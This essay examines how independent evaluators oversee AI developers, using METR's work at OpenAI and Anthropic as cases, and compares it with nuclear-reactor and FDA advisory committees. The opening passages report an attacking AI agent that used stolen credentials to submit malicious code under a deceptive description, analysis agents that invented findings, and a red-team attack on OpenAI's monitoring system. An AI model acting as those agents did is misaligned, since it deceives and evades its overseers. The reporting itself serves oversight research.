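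A more serious problem is that the team used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens and were far too long for three people to read. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and the rest on an internal research model that METR could not query. METR acknowledged that its analysis agents missed a large amount of data while drafting one chart, invented differences between two datasets, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent did not explicitly call this deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies from its analysis agents but was not confident that it would have caught them.

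A second analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI would have had to either let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts or let METR run a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's own machines. The second option seems feasible, although the team had only days.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the high-level scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and METR included marked paraphrases of some of the others. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

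The most revealing passage is a footnote in which METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders into future incidents. It added that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims, but the footnote is direct evidence that the prospect of future invitations can influence a report, even though nobody at OpenAI is known to have mentioned such invitations. The disclosure makes METR's account of itself more believable, but readers still can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

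### METR's funding policy

METR is funded by donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals, plus a small contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept gifts made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It does accept free model access and what it calls "significant free tokens". METR says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

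The distinction between cash and tokens is defensible, because tokens can't pay salaries and an evaluator has to run the model somehow. But free tokens also subsidise METR's general research and engineering, and a developer that withdrew them would raise METR's costs. METR has $71 million in commitments and could probably absorb the increase, but a smaller evaluator might not be able to.

The ban covers companies and their staff, but not governments. UK AISI is one of METR's donors and partners, and it intends to have METR review its July 2026 testing failure. If that review goes ahead, METR will be judging one of its funders.

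### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic offered METR better terms than those in the misalignment review. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff got company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic kept no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

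Anthropic's announcement also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard, but a team that works at the company's desks and uses its laptops and tokens is harder to call operationally independent.

METR's largest project at Anthropic had started two months before the announcement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on model performance, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) pointed out that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased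 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Both figures are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

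Most of the evidence behind that judgement is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, because a study of how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain things a rival would like to copy. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

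METR had secured in advance the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its highest-level conclusions reached the public, so nobody suppressed the finding, but readers who doubt it have little to check. Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on the OpenAI inquiry, had warned about this in September, writing in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" safety claims. In her view, safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. A redacted assessment would be especially awkward if the verdict were binding, because a company that failed would want to see the evidence, and so would its competitors.

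Access to private documents also let METR catch a problem in Anthropic's August risk report that no outside reader could have found. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but put the speed-up at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with what METR had seen. The private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

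The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Anthropic then gave METR more access, which is evidence against the fear that criticism ends an evaluator's invitations. That evidence is limited because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was warning in September that AI was increasingly building its successors, so METR's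 main finding supported the company's public message. Also, none of these reviews could stop a release, and nobody has yet seen how a developer treats an evaluator whose finding has blocked one.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also depends on the company's employees, who know which records exist and what they mean. During the Hugging Face inquiry, METR couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure itself. It had to request datasets, and it spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

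The Wall Street Journal first reported in the autumn of 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside monitors inside it. Korbak wrote separately that he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, that talking to METR was his job, and that he got no further details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both the letter and Korbak's statement.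 The letter said that Balesni, who had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

OpenAI rejects this. In a statement on 9 October, after the letter appeared, it said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

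OpenAI has a reasonable case. It had let outsiders read raw chains of thought from an unreleased model, under negotiated limits on what they could publish. Those limits mean little if employees pass on whatever they think an evaluator should have, and a developer that can't rely on its own staff may let fewer outsiders in. Korbak's account is compatible with this, because he says the company objected to how he communicated, and it may not have objected to the contact itself. Employers also have good reasons not to publish the details of disciplinary cases, so OpenAI's vagueness proves little.

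But without those details, nobody outside can tell whether the three leaked secrets or were just more forthcoming than their managers liked. The effect on other employees may be similar either way. An engineer deciding whether to volunteer an awkward fact to METR now knows that a colleague says he lost his job over such conversations, but doesn't know what the company objected to. A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would have protected both the company and its employees. METR's formal relationship with OpenAI seems to have survived, since on 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which its team attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

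### FrontierMath and a late disclosure

A developer can also use a contract to keep its own role secret. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, a revised version of Epoch's paper acknowledged for the first time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

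OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, conceded that Epoch had made a mistake and should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch set aside some problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, so it could check results independently.

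When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. That doesn't prove OpenAI cheated, because the two tests used different versions of the model, different amounts of computing power and somewhat different problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's funding affected any problem or score. Still, people who had trusted the benchmark in December had reason to doubt it in January, and Epoch could have avoided most of that doubt by naming its funder on the first day.

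### Four ways to pay for evaluation

The main private groups have different rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a payment policy nearly opposite to METR's. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluation should become a normal industry with properly paid evaluators. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, mainly develops auditing standards and leaves the audits to others.

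| Group | Money from developers | Other rules or practice | Where pressure could still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but free access and tokens | No gifts from frontier developers' staff | Access, rate limits, redaction, future invitations |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | No fee that depends on the result; no other grants or investments from clients; recusal for anyone with a financial interest | The same, plus the loss of a paying client |
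| Epoch AI | Paid commissions, alongside grants | Has promised clearer disclosure of funding and data access since FrontierMath | Contract terms, and a funder's ownership of the test |
| AVERI | None from the companies | Has accepted gifts from developers' non-executive staff | Donors who may hold shares in the companies |

Apollo's ban on outcome-based fees removes the most direct financial incentive to give a favorable verdict, but not the hope of a second contract. Evidence from credit ratings and from pollution audits in India suggests that this hope is enough to distort results. METR's rule is stronger, but it relies on donors. They may be able to support a few non-profits that study a few developers, but they are less likely to pay for all the verifiers that California's SB 813 would certify, or for every auditor that developers hire under the September 2026 accord.

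None of these rules deals fully with the movement of staff between evaluators and developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI, as had Brundage. In the other direction, Korbak joined OpenAI from UK AISI and Balesni joined from Apollo. Evaluators gain a great deal from hiring people who have trained frontier models, because they know where to look for problems, and a developer that hires evaluators may test itself better. But Apollo's recusal rule would apply only to a former employee who still holds shares in a developer, not to a current evaluator who hopes for a job there. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would address that, but they would also keep some of the few qualified people out of work they are good at.

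## The nuclear reactor safety committee whose report was withheld

Private AI evaluators negotiate with companies over what they may publish. In 1956, the outside experts who judged the safety of American reactors had no leverage over publication, because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) decided who could read their reports. The AEC was responsible for both licensing civilian reactors and starting a nuclear power industry. When its advisers doubted the safety of a reactor it wanted built, it withheld their report and let construction begin. Congress responded with a law that still governs how such advice reaches the public.

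### The letter of 6 June 1956

The Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium led by Walker Cisler of the utility Detroit Edison, planned to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, which makes plutonium fuel from a form of uranium that can't sustain a chain reaction. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, describes it as the most technically demanding design in the first round of the AEC's programme of privately built power reactors.

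The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time panel of outside experts, had followed the project since early 1955. That November, fuel partly melted in a small experimental breeder that the AEC ran in Idaho. Scientists had reduced the coolant for a test, and an operator who misunderstood a signal began a slow shutdown instead of a fast one. The incident took two seconds. Analysts later found that the fuel rods had bowed as they heated. This sped up the chain reaction, which should slow down as a reactor gets hotter.

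The committee sent its verdict on Fermi to the AEC on 6 June 1956. It knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe, but it didn't have enough information to assure the AEC that the company could run it at that site without danger to the public. It wanted a demonstration that the Idaho instability could not occur in the new design. It also wanted to know whether melted fuel could collect and restart the chain reaction, and whether the containment building would hold if that happened. It doubted that the AEC's research would produce answers before the company's planned startup around 1959 or 1960.

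The members adopted this wording unanimously, but it was a compromise. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the committee's work on fast reactors, belonged to its more optimistic minority. He told the AEC that the committee's duty was to take the most conservative view of the hazard and leave the agency to decide how much risk to accept. He thought the only serious argument against a licence was that nobody had built a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always surprised their designers, and that the surprise could come from an apparently trivial detail.

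### How the letter became public

On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House appropriations subcommittee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony. The AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, asked the same subcommittee for more research money and read out the advisers' conclusions to show why the AEC needed it. He also went to Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. According to Anderson's memoirs, Murray believed that the AEC meant to ignore the danger signs and grant the permit anyway.

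Anderson demanded the full letter. The AEC sent it but asked him to treat it as "administratively confidential", and he returned it. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor a copy. Its officials argued that advisers would be less candid if outsiders read their reports, and that a single report could mislead a reader who hadn't followed the discussions around it. Both arguments have some force, but Harold Price, the head of licensing, had already given the company a copy in mid-June, and the company was able to amend its application in response. The people who would live near the reactor could not read the criticism.

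The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one on 1 August and issued it three days later. Murray voted no after Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, told him that the committee's views had not changed. The majority declined to mention the split vote in the press release.

AEC staff had answered the committee's letter point by point, the company had promised many of the tests the committee wanted, and the permit allowed the company to build the reactor but not to run it. McCullough told his colleagues that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice. The AEC would have had a defensible case if it had published the letter with its reply. Instead, it did not release the letter until 9 October, after three trade unions had challenged the permit, and it admitted that asking Anderson for confidentiality had been a mistake.

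The finding reached the decision-makers unaltered, but it reached the public only because one of them went against the others. Personal quarrels probably helped. Murray often clashed with Strauss, and Anderson had a long-standing feud with Strauss. Many Democrats also wanted the government, rather than private utilities, to build the first power reactors.

### What Congress required in 1957

Anderson attached his remedy to a bill the AEC badly wanted. The Price-Anderson Act provided government cover for reactor accidents, above the amount private insurers would sell, and General Electric had told Congress it would stop work on a large reactor in Illinois without it. The AEC's general manager objected that Anderson's terms would burden the committee, make its members less frank and delay licences, but recommended accepting them to get the rest of the bill. President Eisenhower signed the act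 on 2 September 1957.

The act gave the committee a statutory basis, required it to review every application for a power or test reactor, and required publication of its reports. It also required a public hearing in each case. Mandatory referral stops an agency from avoiding an awkward opinion by never asking for one, and mandatory publication stops it from withholding the opinion it receives.

When McCullough consulted the advisers in late 1956, they agreed that Congress should see the reports it had requested, but most did not want disclosure to become customary. They still adapted quickly to the new law. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957) shows that they were reporting under it on a test reactor in Ohio by 5 November 1957. Their letters from 1958 are still publicly available through the NRC's *ACRS 1958 Letter Reports*.

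Representative Chet Holifield proposed forbidding the AEC to license a reactor after an adverse report from the committee, but the House overwhelmingly rejected the idea. The AEC could therefore still overrule the committee, although it could no longer hide that it had done so.

### A review today, and the complaint about delay

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's safety work in 1975. A review now has four main steps:

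1. The NRC refers the application to the committee. This is compulsory for a permit to build a power reactor or a licence to run one. Changes to an existing licence go to the committee only if the NRC chooses to send them.
2. Members question the applicant and the NRC's own staff, usually in a subcommittee first. The full committee then meets in public, closing parts of the meeting to protect security or trade secrets.
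3. The committee sends the NRC a letter with its collective opinion, to which individual members can add comments. The letter becomes part of the public record.
4. NRC staff reply in writing to the recommendations, and the agency makes the decision.

The committee began holding open meetings well after its letters became public. An NRC volume on the committee's reports dates the open meetings to 1973, the year after Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

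The nuclear industry complains that compulsory referral delays routine licences. A company that wants to build another copy of an approved reactor must go through the committee again, even if neither the design nor the site raises a new question. This is a fair criticism of a rule that Congress wrote when almost every reactor was new. But much of the committee's work takes place during the staff's review, so dropping it might save less time than the complaint suggests. And if the agency decided which applications were routine, it would regain some of the discretion that Congress took away in 1957. It would be safer to let the committee waive a review and publish its reasons.

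Some in the industry once saw the advantage of publicity. In 1957 General Electric and the nuclear insurers backed Anderson's amendments, and the president of an electrical manufacturers' association welcomed them as a way to spread information about reactor hazards.

### The permit in court, and the accident

The unions' challenge to the Fermi permit took almost five years, and construction continued for nearly all of it. At a hearing in 1957, four committee members said they still stood by the June 1956 letter, although research had progressed since. Price had told AEC employees not to testify voluntarily except for the agency, and had warned its consultants that testifying for others might break conflict-of-interest law. Mazuzan and Walker report that no atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions. During the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million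 of research and other help.

An appeals court ruled the permit illegal in June 1960. A year later, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. The majority held that the AEC could allow construction on a provisional safety finding and leave the definitive one until the company applied to operate the reactor. It did not decide whether the reactor was safe. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions, momentum would favor it over the public. The AEC had called the idea of such pressure "quite absurd", since the company knew it was risking its own money. Douglas was more realistic about how officials behave, but the alternative was to demand proof of safety that engineers could perhaps get only by building the reactor.

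The committee remained involved as the company moved towards operation, and in October 1962 it reviewed an application to run Fermi at no more than one megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of its intended power (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)*, 1962).

Some of Fermi's fuel melted on 5 October 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. The plate was part of a late addition meant to make a meltdown less dangerous. The containment held, and nobody was hurt. More than three years later, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was still reviewing preparations for a restart (*Report on Enrico Fermi 1*, 1969).

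The accident supports the advisers' caution more than their specific fears. The instability they had seen in Idaho did not cause it, the melted fuel did not restart the chain reaction, and the building never faced the test they had worried about most. A small melt does not prove that either safeguard would have survived a large one, so the accident does little to vindicate the AEC's staff either. Brooks's warning about trivial details came closest to what happened. The committee had refused to give an assurance that the evidence could not support. It had never predicted an accident, so its refusal would have been sound even if Fermi had run perfectly.

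### The order of May 2025 and the power to dismiss

President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC on 23 May 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) lists the aims as less dependence on foreign technology, fewer regulatory barriers and support for the domestic industry. The order calls for fixed licensing deadlines, including 18 months for applications to build and operate reactors. It also directs the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel" or noteworthy (Federal Register, 2025).

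That minimum is still substantial. Winston & Strawn's *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a law firm's summary, lists the committee's statutory tasks as reviewing safety studies and licence applications and advising on reactor hazards and the adequacy of safety standards. The committee stands to lose the freedom to investigate problems that nobody has referred to it. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*, an automated summary of the notice for the committee's July 2026 meeting, reports that the committee will do work beyond its statutory duties only if the NRC's commissioners direct it to. The cut also comes at a busy time, because the same order gave the NRC until late November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations.

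In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. Hanson said he was given no cause. Congress had allowed presidents to remove NRC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and a 1935 Supreme Court precedent supported such limits at other agencies.

The court overturned that precedent on 29 June 2026 in Trump v. Slaughter, ruling six to three that Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Schonfeld (2026) wrote in *Supreme Court strengthens Trump’s firing power at independent agencies* that the ruling could affect roughly two dozen agencies. The NRC is presumably one of them, since its commissioners had the same protection as Slaughter.

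The 1957 law has nevertheless protected much of the committee's role. Officials dismissed panels of air pollution and vaccine advisers in 2025, but the reactor committee was still scheduled to meet in July 2026, and the order that shrank it kept its statutory duties as a minimum. A president can't cancel those duties by executive order, so the committee must still review new power reactors, and its letters must still be published.

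The law does much less to protect the people who write the letters. The NRC's commissioners appoint the members for four-year terms, and a president can now probably dismiss any commissioner who resists him. The statute caps the committee at fifteen members but sets no minimum, and it guarantees no particular budget or staff size. An administration could therefore meet its duties to refer and publish while leaving the work to a few sympathetic members with little time or technical help. Their letters would still be public, but readers could not know what a stronger committee would have found.

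## Drug advisory committees and industry fees at the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA can approve a new drug without consulting an outside panel, whereas American nuclear regulators must consult their reactor advisers about every new power reactor. When the FDA convenes an advisory committee, the members discuss the drug in public and vote, so anyone can compare their advice with the agency's decision. The companies whose products the FDA judges also pay for much of its drug review through fees, and in exchange the agency works to deadlines. Researchers have analysed hundreds of these votes and decisions, so there is statistical evidence on fees, conflicts of interest and how much weight the agency gives the advice.

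### From application to vote

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The company, called the sponsor, runs the trials and submits the results to FDA doctors and statisticians for review. The law requires substantial evidence that the drug works. This generally means two adequate and well-controlled trials, though one large and unusually persuasive trial can be enough, according to the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020), which staff wrote for a meeting on an Alzheimer's drug.

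If the FDA wants outside advice, the process has five steps:

1. **Referral.** The FDA chooses whether to ask a committee. It has complete discretion over this for drugs, according to RAPS's *FDA’s adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*, an article from a professional society for regulatory staff.
2. **Briefing documents.** The sponsor and the FDA each summarise the evidence for the members, normally in separate documents.
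3. **Open hearing.** After both sides have presented their cases, patients, doctors and campaigners can speak.
4. **Questions and vote.** The FDA writes the questions. Members discuss them, vote, and explain their votes for the record.
5. **Decision.** FDA officials approve or reject the drug, and they are free to disagree with the committee.

The agency therefore decides whether the committee votes and on what question. The open hearing is also less representative than it sounds. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest* describes a review of 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023, in which 43% of public speakers reported a conflict of interest. PharmaVoice noted that the true share could be higher, because the FDA encourages speakers to disclose conflicts but doesn't require it. Over a third of the payments speakers reported were for travel and lodging,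 and some patients could not have come without them. But a systematic review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), found that speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of testifying in the drug's favour.

### Fees and deadlines

Until 1992, taxpayers funded drug review. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let the FDA charge drug companies, and in return the agency promised faster decisions. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In 2008, the agency's goal was to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months of an application, or within six months for priority drugs. Fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews that year, and roughly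 two-thirds of its human drugs programme by the early 2020s.

The law expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate the next set of goals with industry representatives, which gives the industry a regular chance to bargain over how its regulator works. The officials then send the result to Congress, which has a strong reason to pass whatever the two sides have agreed because a lapse would leave the FDA unable to pay many of its reviewers.

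An individual company has much less leverage. It owes the fee when it applies, whatever the FDA decides, and it can't take its drug to a more lenient American regulator. A credit rating agency, by contrast, can lose a client by giving a bad rating. Any pressure from user fees is therefore more likely to affect the overall speed of reviews than the verdict on a particular drug.

In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether that speed had led to safety problems. They found that approvals had clustered just before the deadlines. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times, and the odds of a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.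 Both estimates were very imprecise, and the confidence interval for the first ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

The FDA found errors in Carpenter's data. He admitted to missing four or five black box warnings but said "a whole bunch" were missing from the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Serious safety problems later emerged with 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others, compared with 14% and 3% in the original figures. The correction reduces the overall odds ratio from about five to a little over three. An FDA economist published a reply alongside Carpenter's letter, and a spokesperson said the agency had not yet had a chance to review the new analysis.

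The percentages work out to about 13 drugs with problems in one group and 11 in the other, which is weak evidence for a claim about a whole system. Deadline pressure is still a plausible explanation. Difficult applications might take longest to review and be riskiest regardless of deadlines, but the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and those should have been some of the most difficult. The FDA can meet a deadline without approving the drug, by rejecting the application or asking for more data. Slow reviews also harm patients who are waiting for a drug that works.

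### Advisers with ties to the sponsor

Committee members must disclose their financial interests to the FDA, which can grant a waiver to someone with a conflict. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006), the agency at the time considered whether the interest was too small to be likely to affect the member's integrity and whether the government's need for that person outweighed the conflict. Congress tightened the rules in 2007 and relaxed them in 2012. The usual argument for waivers is that the people who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies trying to treat it.

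The best evidence on whether such ties matter comes from Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*. The study covers 15 years of drug committee meetings, from 1997 to 2011, with 1,379 members and 15,739 individual votes. It compares members who had financial ties with members who had none:

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties |
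|---|---|
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 times |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times, which could easily be chance |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 times |

If a member with no financial ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, the same member would have about a 60% chance with a tie only to the sponsor and about an 83% chance while serving on the sponsor's advisory board. Genevieve Kanter, who wrote the study and now publishes under this name, gave a similar figure of 85% for advisory board members in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. She concluded that a financial tie is not in itself a reason for outrage and that its nature has to be examined.

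Members with ties to several firms may have less to gain from any one of them, or their opposing interests may cancel out. The ties also may not cause the votes. Companies probably recruit advisers who already think well of their drugs and would have voted yes without being paid. A disqualification rule would keep these advisers off the committee either way, but it would remove a bias created by money only if the payments had influenced their votes.

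A biased vote may also make no difference to the result, since one or two votes rarely change a lopsided outcome. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on research that found little practical effect on outcomes, and the 2026 systematic review found mixed evidence on members' votes.

In 2025, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary restricted drug company employees from serving on the committees, except where a statute requires them. The restriction is less strict than it sounds, because industry representatives on drug committees already could not vote. Patient and consumer representatives may be a bigger gap. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives' links with advocacy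 groups that drug companies fund.

### How often the FDA follows the advice

Two studies of how the FDA responds to its advisers seem to contradict each other. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. This suggests that the FDA is more cautious than its advisers.

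In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) looked at 409 meetings of drug advisory committees between 2010 and 2021. They found that the FDA eventually approved 97% of the new drugs that committees had favoured and a third of those they had opposed, which suggests that the agency is more lenient than its advisers.

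The studies differ mainly in how long they followed the drugs. Zhang and colleagues counted what the FDA had done within about a year, while Daval and colleagues followed the drugs until November 2022. At one year, even Daval and colleagues found that the FDA had followed 85% of yes votes and 88% of no votes. Many of the drugs still unapproved at that point were approved later. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. Sponsors may have produced better evidence in the meantime, so a late approval doesn't necessarily mean that officials ignored the committee. But the FDA rarely brought the advisers back to review the new evidence.

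Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, also reported that 27 of the meetings dealt with safety measures for drugs already on sale, such as new warnings. The FDA went against the committee after 13 of them, and in 12 of those cases it had not taken a recommended measure within a year. Officials were slow to approve new drugs and also slow to restrict old ones, which looks more like a preference for leaving things as they are than a consistent preference for safety.

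High agreement doesn't prove that the votes change decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the FDA, that they may only predict what it was going to do, or that the FDA may organise meetings to favour the outcome it wants. They also found that the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An earlier study they cite found that committees reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6% of those approved in 2021. An agency that chooses when to ask for advice can avoid the advice it expects to dislike and still keep its record of following what it receives. Nobody has shown that the FDA did this, but it would not be visible in the agreement rate.

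### The aducanumab votes

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears plaques of the protein amyloid beta from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials of it in March 2019, after an independent committee judged them unlikely to succeed. The company's reanalysis of the data suggested a modest benefit at a high dose in one trial, Study 302, but not in the other, Study 301.

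Much of what is known about the next two years comes from *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the staff of two House committees, who had obtained 500,000 pages of documents. In June 2019 the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together. Over the following year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, and neither side kept an official record of at least 66 of them. FDA statisticians took part at first, but they received no more invitations to the working group after they raised concerns about the analyses around October 2019.

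FDA staff and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The agency had previously done this only nine times, all for cancer drugs. Biogen saw the FDA's responses to its arguments in advance, and the FDA asked the company to take a paragraph that agency staff had written and move it into Biogen's section. The statisticians first saw the document two or three days before their comments were due.

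The committee met on 6 November 2020. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reported that Tristan Massie, the FDA's own statistical reviewer, told the meeting there was "no compelling, substantial evidence" that the drug worked and called for another study. Members complained that the joint document played down the conflict between the trials, according to Citeline's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?*. In its first question, the FDA even told them to judge Study 302 "without regard for Study 301". BioSpace (2020) reported the results of the first two votes, and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* the last two.

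| Question, in brief | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier trial, Study 103, support that? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, can Study 302 be the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

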